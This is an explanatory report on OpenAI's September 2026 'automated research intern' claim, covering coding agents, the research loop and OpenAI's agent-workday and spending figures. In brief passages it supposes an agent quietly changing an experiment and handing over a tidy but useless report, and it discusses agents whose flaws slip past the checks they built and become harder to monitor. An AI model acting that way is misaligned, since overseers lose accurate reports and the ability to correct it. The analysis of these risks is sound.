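# OpenAI's automated research intern: what the company announced in September 2026 and how to judge it

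## What OpenAI announced, and how AI research is done

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern". It used the term for an AI system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The announcement appeared in the post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which also charts how the company's researchers use AI in their daily work. OpenAI had set this goal in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026, and reported that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It also restated its next goal, which is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. That system would be able to deliver larger research projects largely on its own, under human supervision.

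OpenAI's charts concern the coding agents that its researchers keep running through the working day. The company did not release a product called "research intern". It had begun to roll out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, only days earlier, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), but the charts are not specific to that model. To judge the claim, a reader needs some idea of what these agents do and how AI researchers spend their time.

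### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, joined to a program that lets it act on a computer. OpenAI's coding agent is called Codex, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works. The program first combines the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a "tool call", a request to run a command, such as listing the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model replies with a message to the user.

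In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that a model would learn better if training began with very small adjustments and increased them more slowly than usual. The researcher asks an agent to try this on a small model and compare the result with the standard training method. The agent finds the code that sets the size of the adjustments, edits it, starts the training run on the company's computers and checks the log from time to time. After an hour, the run crashes because the chips have run out of memory. The agent reads the error message, changes a setting and restarts the run. When the run finishes, the agent writes a short report with the two results side by side.

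Such a task can go wrong without anyone noticing when the agent fixes the crash. One quick fix is to halve the number of examples that the model sees before each adjustment. Training then runs, but the new run differs from the standard recipe in two respects, so the comparison no longer answers the researcher's question. A careless agent would hand over a tidy but useless report, while a careful one would find another fix or run the standard recipe again with the same change. The closing message in Bolin's loop shows only that the agent has stopped, so somebody still has to check whether the work is right. An intervention is when a person steps in during the task to correct or redirect the agent, and the number of interventions matters a good deal to whether the word "intern" fits.

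OpenAI's research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run of an earlier model, track patterns during training, and propose fixes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. A researcher can run several agents at once, and an agent can start others, called subagents, to do parts of a job.

This activity is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. A model handles each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary. Outside customers reach OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), a connection between their software and OpenAI's, and pay by the token. OpenAI's dollar figures for its researchers' use of agents are based on the API price, which is what an outside customer would pay for the same use. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that these figures don't show what OpenAI pays to run the models.

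Agents use tokens quickly because each step sends the whole history to the model again. In a task of a hundred steps, the model processes the output of the first command about a hundred times. Codex avoids some of this repeated work by reusing earlier computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed. The amount of text a model can handle at once, its context window, is also limited. When a session nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version. An agent on a very long task may therefore be working from a summary of its earlier steps, which is one reason why an agent that succeeds at an hour-long task will not necessarily succeed at one that takes a week.

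### The research loop

AI research at a company like OpenAI is mostly experimental, because researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change will help and have to try it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that came out on the same day as the announcement, describes even the largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

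OpenAI describes the work as a loop for getting an improvement into one of its core models. Researchers design the improvement, such as a new training schedule like the one above or a better source of data. They also have to write evaluations, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring method, to tell whether the changed model is any better. The idea then needs infrastructure, meaning software that spreads a training run across many chips, saves its progress and recovers when a machine fails. The test has to happen at scale because an idea that looks good on a small model may do nothing on a large one. During a run, researchers look for bugs and for unsafe or misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended. Improvements that pass these checks go into a core training run, where they have to work together with everybody else's.

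OpenAI's account repeatedly mentions reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. For a programming task, the score might depend on whether the code passes its tests. Pachocki explains that to encourage good conduct, developers usually have another AI judge the model's actions against written principles. He also observes that present methods improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to score. This suggests that agents will be better at getting code to run than at deciding which experiment should get the chips.

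In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball judged that models were still unreliable at running experiments over several days and often failed altogether to come up with interesting hypotheses. Ball did not think this ruled out large effects. On Ball's account, most AI research is tedious work for small gains in efficiency, and much of that work is software engineering. Laboratory executives have long treated the line between researcher and engineer as artificial, and OpenAI gives both the title "Member of the Technical Staff". If Ball is right about how much of research is engineering, an agent that is good only at programming can already do a large part of a researcher's job.

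Speeding up one step of the research loop does not speed up the whole loop in proportion. OpenAI stresses that a failure at any step can hold up everything else. Suppose that one pass through the loop takes ten days, five spent writing code and five spent waiting for runs and deciding what to do with the results. Agents that write the code ten times faster cut the total to five and a half days, so the loop runs less than twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks. It names computing power as a further limit, since faster programming does not produce more chips for experiments.

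### Why automate research, and why some people fear it

The wider idea behind the announcement is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's post used the abbreviation without spelling it out. This matters a little because people use the term for quite different degrees of automation. In a June 2026 policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI applied it to any AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and said that early signs were already visible. Kahn uses it for models that design and build the next generation with little human intervention. A research intern that works as described would be evidence of RSI in OpenAI's broad sense but would fall well short of Kahn's definition.

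Automated research appeals to laboratories first because it could multiply those small gains. Ball cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, that they add up to about a fourfold improvement a year in what a laboratory can get from the same computing power. If the gains grew in step with the workforce, ten times as many researchers would turn fourfold into fortyfold. Ball finds that unlikely and also considers a doubling, to eightfold, and a 20 per cent increase, to 4.8-fold. Even the lowest figure would help a laboratory in a close race, and Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI also says the public would benefit, because automated research could make advanced AI cheaper and help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Pachocki regards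 defence as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, since people will need capable and trustworthy AI to protect computer systems and infrastructure against dangerous AI.

Kahn writes that many safety experts worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve faster than people can keep them in check. This might begin in the research loop. If agents design the improvements, write the evaluations and look for misbehaviour, a flaw in the agents may slip past the checks they built. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, that work on alignment may not keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Kahn finds the position circular, since the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful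 AI. His criticism is partly fair. The need for defences is a reason to keep up with other developers' systems, but it does not settle how fast everyone should go, and Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating the research is right for the field. A company can hold both views, but it then depends on others to agree to the slower pace.

### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI warns that its measurements are preliminary and cover most but not all of its researchers' use of agents. It says easily counted measures, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how they relate to research progress. It does not expect the overall pace of progress to match the growth in these counts. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

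OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. A figure for the "median researcher" may therefore describe an infrastructure engineer who spends the day on the kind of programming that agents do best, or a project manager who seldom needs them. The figures alone do not show whether this broad definition raises or lowers the median.

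OpenAI also set the goal, chose the measures and announced the result itself. In its favour, it published far more than the claim required, and it argues that the law should require AI companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*, a new OpenAI employee passed on a colleague's call for other companies to release similar data. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", on where the agents' performance remains uneven.

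### What a judge of the claim has to settle

Judging whether OpenAI met its goal starts with comparing the wording of its 2025 promise and its 2026 claim to see whether they describe the same system. The next step is to interpret the two figures that drew the most attention, which means asking how much work an hour of agent running time represents and what a researcher's daily token bill can show. It also matters which parts of the research loop the agents take on, whether they finish jobs that would take a person days, and how much help they need. It makes sense to ask whether OpenAI's research as a whole went faster, and whether evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion, only after answering those questions.

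Control is a separate matter, because an intern that does good work may still be poorly controlled. Judging it means asking what went wrong with OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, how the company then restricted them, and which safety thresholds and outside checks apply to them now. Both the verdict on the September 2026 deadline and the weight to give the March 2028 date depend on all of this.

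## What the goal said in 2025 and what was claimed in 2026

OpenAI set a deadline for its automated research intern before it defined what would count as one. Between October 2025 and September 2026, its leaders described the goal in several ways, some much harder to satisfy than others.

### The goal in October 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki gauged progress by how long people would need for the tasks a model can do. He estimated that models could then do tasks that take people about five hours, citing contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a significant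 amount of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". By March 2028, the company wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong. Altman said OpenAI had missed goals badly before, and called it "plausible" that the company would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September. Neither explained that day what a system would have to do to qualify as an intern. Later in the broadcast, Altman argued that it was more useful to aim for a true automated researcher by 2028 "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone.

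Altman summarised the livestream the next day in a post on X, which the Bluesky thread *automated research* reproduces. In the post he used the phrase "automated AI research intern" and added that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips used to train and run AI models. He described both dates as internal goals. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he thought the possible effects were large enough that the public should know about it.

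Journalists mostly understood the goal as a comparison with people. A reporter for The Information took Pachocki to be predicting AI that could do research at the level of a research intern, and Harvey (2025) wrote of an "intern-level research assistant" in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. On that reading, the test would be to give a system and a human intern the same work and compare the results.

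On a looser reading, the goal required only an agent that could carry out clearly described experiments for a person, and even then OpenAI had little left to do to reach it. The Bluesky thread includes a post, apparently from the same days, in which a user called xjdr reported that Codex now ran most of their experiments. In xjdr's example, the agent was managing 16 runs in parallel. Two long runs had crashed. The agent had traced the fault to its own wrong assumption about the size of an array, corrected the code and restarted both runs, and it planned to report again once they had run for a while.

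### Pachocki's explanations in spring 2026

In March 2026 Pachocki said he was looking for a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, that is 24 hours, nearly five times the figure he had given for the models of October. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because contest problems have known answers and research tasks often do not. Heaven called the intern "autonomous" and expected it to take on a small number of specific research problems by itself.

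The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports an example Pachocki gave from his own work in the same interview. Six months before the deadline, he said AI could finish over a weekend experiments that would once have taken him a week to code. But he would not yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", and he still designed complex systems himself.

A podcast host then asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached its goal. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), he answers that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it would work "mostly autonomously", or in how specific its task has to be. He did not expect OpenAI to have a system that year that people could simply tell to improve a model's abilities or solve alignment. He thought OpenAI had the pieces for narrower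 requests, such as trying out a particular idea for improving a model or running an evaluation differently, and mostly needed to put them together.

Agents can rank differently on working time and specificity. One agent might work alone for three days on a precisely described comparison of fifty settings, while another might accept a vague request but need correcting every hour. Pachocki ranked the intern below the researcher but gave no threshold on either measure for counting a system as an intern.

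Later in the interview, according to an edited transcript from The Transcript Desk, Pachocki said that anyone who wants to build something larger than an intern can manage must still supervise the work and have an overall vision of which pieces fit together. He also thought that models able to work autonomously for a couple of days were not very far away. In spring 2026, then, he evidently expected the intern to work for long stretches with little help.

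The comparison with a person came from Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked him whether the company was making progress towards its intern. Brown replied that he would choose GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. He knows the work well, so his preference is some evidence of the model's usefulness. But Palazzolo does not specify the tasks, their length or the amount of checking he had in mind. A researcher might also prefer the model because it can start at once, even if a good intern would produce better work by the end of the summer.

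### The definition and the claim of September 2026

OpenAI published its formal definition of a research intern in the same post where it announced that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Nearly every phrase of the definition affects how much OpenAI was claiming.

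Limiting the tasks to "well-defined" ones leaves people to define them, which is an early and difficult part of research. Testing the new training schedule in the earlier example is well defined once the researcher has chosen the change, the model to try it on and the recipe to compare it with. "Find out why this model learns so slowly" is not well defined, because the agent would first have to decide what might be wrong and what evidence would settle it.

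"Under human direction" could mean that a researcher describes a task on Monday and collects the result on Thursday, or that the researcher checks in every hour to correct the agent. Only the first resembles the system that Pachocki described in the spring, so how often people have to intervene is more informative than the phrase itself.

OpenAI also wrote that the system "can" do these tasks and that they "include" some that take a few days. An agent that finished one such task in twenty could fit that wording, though few researchers would want to rely on it. The company did not state what success rate it required, how many tasks it counted or which of its measurements it based the claim on. The claim is somewhat stronger than Pachocki's in March in one respect, because it refers to a "skilled researcher" rather than "a person". Work that takes an experienced researcher three days may well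 take a newcomer a week or more.

Altman was much less careful three weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *'We now have an AI research intern'*, reports his keynote on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for developers. Altman told the audience of 2,500 that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach this goal within 12 months, and that it had done so a few weeks before the keynote: "We now have an AI research intern." His colleague Tejal Patwardhan then gave a figure for day-long tasks that OpenAI's models complete without help, but in the words quoted, Altman didn't define the term or say who had done the measuring.

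A developer who heard only Altman's keynote could easily imagine something closer to a digital colleague than OpenAI had claimed in writing. The qualifications were in the post, and a keynote is a poor place for definitions. Altman also presented the goal as a prediction, though he had once called it plausible and warned that it might fail totally. Whether it deserves credit as a successful forecast is a separate question.

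The tone on safety also changed. In the September post, OpenAI made the claim but admitted that it did not know how to automate AI research fully and safely. Huamani (2026) notes in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* that Altman did not raise safety concerns on stage, although the company had said the day before that it was holding back a new model because of them. Constantin reports that Altman did discuss safety in a television interview before the keynote.

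### The wordings side by side

The table compares what OpenAI's leaders said in October 2025 and spring 2026 with the written claim of 6 September. It leaves out the DevDay keynote, where Altman mentioned the goal by name but didn't restate its terms.

| Element | October 2025: livestream and X post | Spring 2026: Pachocki's interviews | 6 September 2026: OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | AI research, with no further detail | Specific technical ideas, such as a change to an evaluation | Well-defined research tasks |
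| Length of task | Not stated | A few days of a person's work | Includes tasks of a few days for a skilled researcher |
| Degree of autonomy | "Automated", but also an "assistant" | Mostly autonomous, for shorter periods than the 2028 researcher | Not stated |
| Human role | Researchers, whose work the interns speed up | People set specific tasks and supervise anything larger | People direct the work |
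| Computing scale | "Hundreds of thousands of GPUs" | More than current use, with no number | Not stated |
| Effect on research | Meaningful acceleration of OpenAI's researchers | Not part of the distinction | Discussed separately from the definition |
| Who measures | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |

The subject, the date and the idea of an intern working for human researchers go back to October 2025. Pachocki added the length of the tasks later, but still half a year before the deadline, so OpenAI cannot have invented it to fit the final result. It also made the goal harder, since agents could already do some shorter experiments in 2025. "Well-defined" is close to what Pachocki said in the spring about specific ideas. On these points, OpenAI made a vague goal more specific without making it easier.

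OpenAI retreated on autonomy. The intern Pachocki described would work mostly on its own, and Heaven's readers would have expected to give it a problem and get back an answer. By September, OpenAI no longer specified how much the agent had to do alone. It disclosed in the same post that agents still need substantial steering on long tasks. A system that needs that much steering can meet the September wording without matching the spring description.

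The September definition also leaves out usefulness. In October 2025 Pachocki described the interns by their effect, which was to accelerate OpenAI's researchers. The new definition includes only the tasks, and OpenAI treats acceleration as a separate finding, consistent with its data and the impression of many employees. An agent could meet this definition by carrying out a task under human direction, yet save nobody any time. For example, a researcher might spend one day describing a task precisely and two days checking and repairing the agent's work, when doing the task without the agent would also have taken three days.

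### Whether OpenAI reached the promised computing scale

The number of GPUs was the most concrete part of Altman's 2025 post, and OpenAI did not report in September 2026 that it had reached that number. The company published its agents' running time and the price of their tokens, but calculating the number of chips from either figure would require more information, such as how many agents share a chip and how much of their running time they spend waiting for other programs. OpenAI does discuss GPUs in its 2026 post, but it gives percentage changes in how it divided them among training workloads during August, which do not show how many chips the intern runs on.

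Altman never explained what the number covered. He may have meant hundreds of thousands of GPUs working together on a few hard questions. Pachocki said in the livestream that for problems that really matter, such as scientific breakthroughs, people should be willing to devote entire data centres to test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. Altman could equally have meant the combined total for a large number of ordinary agents, perhaps including the experiments they start. OpenAI's September account is closer to this second reading, because it describes many researchers who each run several agents.

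Altman's post does not mention computing power, but this does not refute the claim, since a system that did the same research on a tenth of the chips would be a better one. Still, nobody outside the company can confirm that OpenAI met the computing power part of the goal.

### What "research intern" does not mean

The name has encouraged some misunderstandings. The Decoder wrote in the spring that the intern was "set to ship in September", as if customers could buy it. OpenAI had promised only to have such a system, and one used internally would meet that goal. Dots, the new agents that Altman presented at DevDay, are a separate product that carries out ongoing tasks for customers.

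"System" in the definition is best understood as the whole coding agent rather than the model alone, and the intern is not tied to a particular model. Brown made his comparison with GPT-5.6 in July, while OpenAI's charts cover the agents its researchers used between January and August, when the company changed its models more than once. OpenAI did not name a version that failed and a later one that passed, so it is hard to say when it met the goal.

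OpenAI also does not claim that the intern chooses its own research questions. Kahn associates that ability with the automated researcher planned for 2028, and Pachocki had ruled out a system in 2026 that could act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment". In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

### Comparison with a human intern

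Research interns in AI are often doctoral students, and they typically spend a summer, rather than a few days, on a single project. Such a project consists of many small tasks and the decisions between them, such as whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or only that the test was badly designed. OpenAI's definition covers the small tasks, but a supervisor can still make the decisions, so an agent could meet the definition without being able to do what a good human intern does in three months.

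Agents have advantages that no intern can match, since a researcher can start ten of them in a morning and they can work through the night. Brown's preference is understandable for a large batch of clearly described programming tasks.

A human intern also learns on the job, and by the tenth week knows the company's code, has made the usual mistakes and has some sense of which results to distrust. A language model's internal settings ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns during a task comes from the text it is working with. Pachocki thinks this matters less than critics suppose. In the podcast he says that learning from instructions and examples in the prompt is much more data-efficient than further training by trial and error, and that he expects it to get much better. He would like AI systems to read a company's internal messages and learn from them as colleagues do.

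This may narrow the gap, but the learning still depends on what somebody saves and gives to the agent next time. Without notes from its last session, an agent can repeat a mistake that a student would remember. OpenAI can also improve its interns by training a better model and giving it to every researcher at once, which isn't possible with a group of students. But a researcher who has corrected an agent for weeks may see little improvement until the new model arrives.

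Laboratories also take interns to train and recruit future researchers. Palazzolo reported that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. *It's the lessons we learned along the way*, an essay about trying to do a month of an intern's work in a weekend with ChatGPT, gives some weight to the argument that young researchers have always been a burden in one sense, and that supporting them was an investment in the next generation. An agent may remove that burden, but it does not become a senior researcher who can supervise others.

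This is a practical problem under OpenAI's definition, because an intern that works under human direction needs people who can define a good task and recognise a bad result. Many such people learned these skills by doing the tasks that agents are now taking over. Kahn quotes Pachocki as saying that the core challenge of automating AI research is to do it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". If laboratories stop training newcomers because agents do the junior work, they will have fewer people able to contribute to that process.

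## How to read "3.1 agent-workdays per human workday"

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor". An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, whatever the agent achieved. The figure therefore compares how long the agents ran with how long people worked. The word "effort" makes it easier to mistake this for a comparison of how much each got done.

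### How the ratio works

OpenAI adds up the running time of agents across its whole research organisation, divides the total by eight hours to get agent-workdays, and divides those by the number of days that people worked. At a ratio of 3.1, agents run for an average of 24.8 hours (3.1 × 8) for each day a person works, or about one agent running round the clock for each person in the organisation. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) also calculates 24.8 hours per person.

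The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes the running time of every simultaneous agent. For example, four agents that each run for 6.2 hours during the working day add up to 24.8 hours. The investor Tunguz pictures one engineer supervising three shifts of machine work while awake for only one. Some researchers may well work like that, but OpenAI has not published what time of day its agents run.

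If OpenAI counted the hours that agents ran on the weekend but only five human workdays, the agents in the example ran for 124,000 hours over seven days. That is about 17.7 hours per person per calendar day, compared with 24 for one agent running without a break.

The trend in this ratio is clearer than its level. OpenAI says agents' total running time was below people's working time before June 2026, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months. The company's November report gives a newer average of 5.7 agent-workdays, or 45.6 hours, per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The newsletter describes this as an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half a workday.

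Agents almost certainly ran for longer in October than in August, but nobody can calculate the exact increase from the two ratios, 3.1 for August and 5.7 for October, because OpenAI may have divided by different things. In September it compared agents' running time with human workdays, whereas the October figure is an average per researcher per day. If those days include weekends, the October figure would be nearly 8 on a five-day basis. If the average leaves out people who used no agents, the figure for the whole organisation would be below 5.7.

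An average of 24.8 hours also doesn't describe a typical researcher. If 100 of the 1,000 people in the example each kept about five agents running round the clock, they would account for half of all the running time, and the other 900 would average less than 14 hours. Usage at OpenAI was very uneven in June. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had it running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. These figures cover every department, so they don't show how running time was distributed among researchers in August. But the gap between typical and heavy users in OpenAI's figures for researchers' spending suggests that researchers' average running time was also well above the median.

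### What counts as running time

OpenAI did not explain in its September post when it counts an agent as running. The rules that Johnston and colleagues used in June are the best available guide, although the company has not said whether it applied them again. Johnston and colleagues added up the time an agent took to respond at each step, including gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses. They excluded longer gaps, which often mean the agent has paused or is waiting for the user. They counted the full time of every overlapping agent and left out agents that ran as part of an automated batch.

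The 30-minute rule can make a large difference in AI research, where agents often wait for training runs. If an agent checks the log of a ten-hour run every 20 minutes, all ten hours count as running time. If it does essentially the same job but checks every 40 minutes, only the few minutes it spends reading the log count.

OpenAI does not say whether the 3.1 includes time worked by subagents, although it does include them when it counts how many agents a researcher runs at once. Jungco assumes that the 3.1 includes their time, which is plausible. Suppose an agent divides a job among three subagents and waits an hour while they work. This adds one hour to the total if only the main agent's time counts, three if only the subagents' time counts, and four if both count.

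The human side of the ratio is also unclear. OpenAI refers to a standard eight-hour workday but does not say whether it measured people's hours or assumed eight each. If researchers worked ten-hour days, the ratio of agent hours to human hours would be about 2.5. It is also unclear how the company counted people on leave in mid-August. However, OpenAI's data miss some of its researchers' agent use, so the agents' total running time must be somewhat higher than reported, which would raise the ratio.

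### How the ratio can change without more research

Even under fixed rules, the ratio can rise or fall while researchers get the same useful results. The table starts from the example's 24.8 hours and changes only how the agents produce those results.

| What changes | Agent hours per person per workday | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| For each person, an agent also waits eight hours for a training run | 32.8 | 4.1 |
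| Failed attempts add a quarter to the running time | 31.0 | 3.9 |
| Two agents attempt every task and the researcher uses one result | 49.6 | 6.2 |
| The agents do everything twice as fast | 12.4 | 1.55 |
| The model is twice as fast, but half the original time was spent waiting for other programs | 18.6 | 2.3 |

Some of this extra running time may be worthwhile. A researcher who asks two agents to find the same bug might get the answer sooner, or notice that they disagree. Other running time achieves nothing. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a technique in which a program repeatedly gives an agent the same instructions until the job is done. METR notes that such an agent may keep running without doing any real work.

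The last two rows show that a better model can lower the ratio. If agents finished the same tasks in half the time, researchers would be better off, but the ratio would fall to 1.55. In practice, researchers would probably give the agents more to do, and the ratio might not fall. This makes the ratio hard to compare between months in which researchers used different models, as they did in 2026.

### How many agents run at once

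Part of the growth in running time comes from researchers using several agents in parallel. OpenAI reports that a growing share of researchers run four or more at once. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents, according to The Rundown AI.

A daily peak is the largest number of agents a person has running at once that day, and OpenAI includes subagents in the count. A single request can therefore produce a peak of four, if the agent that receives it starts three subagents and keeps running alongside them. The peak may also be very short. In their June study, Johnston and colleagues treated agents as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

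A peak of four agents does not mean that four agents worked all day, because peaks can be much higher than averages. METR measured how many agents seven of its technical staff had running, on average, while at least one was active. The heaviest user often had ten or more sessions open but averaged only 2.74 active agents, including subagents. The other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57. These figures date from January 2026 and cover only seven people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they do not show what is normal at OpenAI.

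Parallel work is nevertheless far more common at OpenAI than elsewhere. In one week of June, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at the company ran five or more agents at once, and only 10.7 per cent never ran more than one. About two thirds of both business and individual customers never ran more than one. OpenAI's employees know the tools well and can use them without limit, which helps to explain the difference.

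### Why it does not mean three days of research output

Kahn opened his *Fortune* article by writing that OpenAI was using agents to produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers worked. The OpenAI wording he quoted further down does not support this. His opening would be accurate only if an hour of agent running time yielded as much research as an hour of a researcher's work, and OpenAI has published no figure comparing the two.

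Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, draws a more modest conclusion in *The Work Now Within Reach*, an essay about the company's business prospects. She repeats the ratio and argues that agents give researchers more capacity to pursue promising ideas, which can be true whether the additional capacity is large or small. But she also repeats the word "effort" without explaining that the figure is based on running time, so her readers could easily make the same mistake as Kahn.

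An hour of an agent's running time can be worth much less or much more than an hour of a person's work. An agent that spends the hour waiting, or pursuing a wrong explanation for a crash, may produce nothing useful. An agent may also write in minutes a program that would take a person all afternoon.

METR tried to measure the value of its own staff's agent sessions more directly. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results without AI, counting rejected work as zero. It then divided that estimate by the time the staff member spent working with the agents. In one session, a person sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which the model estimated would take a person about 13 hours. Across the seven people, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person who averaged 2.74 agents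 had an estimated saving of 11.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for the person who averaged 1.07.

These results do not suggest that Kahn's threefold figure is too low. METR thinks productivity rose substantially less than the time savings imply, because people choose tasks that suit the agents and sometimes give them work that would not otherwise have been worth doing. In a small check, one staff member judged that nearly half of the estimated human time in their sample was for work they would not have done without AI. The results do show that the number of agents someone runs is a poor measure of what they accomplish. Similar estimates for OpenAI's researchers would be far more informative than how long their agents run.

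Adding the agents' contribution to the researchers' own would also be a mistake, because researchers have less time for their own work when they direct agents and fix what the agents produce. Jungco is right that the ratio does not show that productivity rose 3.1-fold.

### What it does show about delegation

The ratio is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers have delegated a large and growing amount of activity to agents. Occasional requests for help with code are unlikely to add up to several times the researchers' own working time. The ratio is weaker evidence that the agents' work is valuable, because researchers with no usage limit can start agents on tasks that have only a small chance of producing something useful.

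The figure also gives a rough idea of how much agent activity there is to supervise. If a researcher whose agents run for 24.8 hours spends two hours a day checking on them, each minute of checking has to cover more than 12 minutes of running time, or nearly 23 at October's 45.6 hours. Hours spent waiting for a training run need little attention, so the work of supervising agents depends more on what they produce. A single day-long task leaves one result to check, though an early mistake may have spoiled everything that followed. If the agents do 25 one-hour tasks instead, there are 25 results to check, and somebody also has to describe each task well enough for an agent to begin.

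## How to read the spending of $600 and $7,000 a day

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The researcher at the 90th percentile, a heavier user than about nine in ten researchers, was using more than $7,000 a day.

The two figures also set a minimum for the average. In a group of 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users would account for at least $70,000 a day, and the 40 people between them and the median for at least $24,000. The average is therefore at least $940 per person, even if the other 50 used nothing. Those 50 used at most about $30,000 in total, less than half as much as the top ten.

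Both sums cover only inference. If an agent writes a short script that starts a training run on a thousand chips, the sums include the tokens it used to write the script, which may cost a few dollars, but not the much more expensive training run.

### How use grew during the year

OpenAI published a chart of the median researcher's daily use. As Willison (2026) describes it, the line stays near zero through February, then rises to about $50 by April and $150 by June. It stays at roughly $150 to $165 into July, then climbs steeply to about $600 in August. These are approximate readings from a chart, but the multiple by which use rose clearly depends on the starting month. August use was about four times June's and twelve times April's. The multiple from February can't be estimated reliably because the starting value was so small.

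The research group Epoch AI fitted trend lines to this growth, allowing the rate to change at certain dates. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that use had recently been doubling about once a month. The twelvefold rise since April averages one doubling every five to six weeks, which fits his estimate reasonably well, although most of the increase came in one burst. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply use by 4,096 and bring the median researcher to about $2.5 million a day, so the estimate is not a forecast.

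Use by the heaviest users apparently kept growing in the autumn. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. That is more than triple the August figure if it is again the 90th percentile, but the two numbers are not comparable if it is the single heaviest user.

### What may have caused the climb in late July

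Willison's best guess is that OpenAI gave its staff access in late July to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A better model could raise the bill because researchers would give it more work and each token might cost more. The dates partly support this guess. OpenAI was already running training experiments with Astra-class models in late July, so some version of the model existed. But on 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and the median bill was still high or rising in the following weeks. Either the restriction had little effect on researchers' everyday agents, or something else was also raising the bill.

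One possible explanation is the security work itself. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions, so research teams had to rework their procedures. Coding agents are well suited to rewriting scripts for a new environment. But that work would have raised spending only temporarily, and the later signs of growth make it unlikely to be the main explanation.

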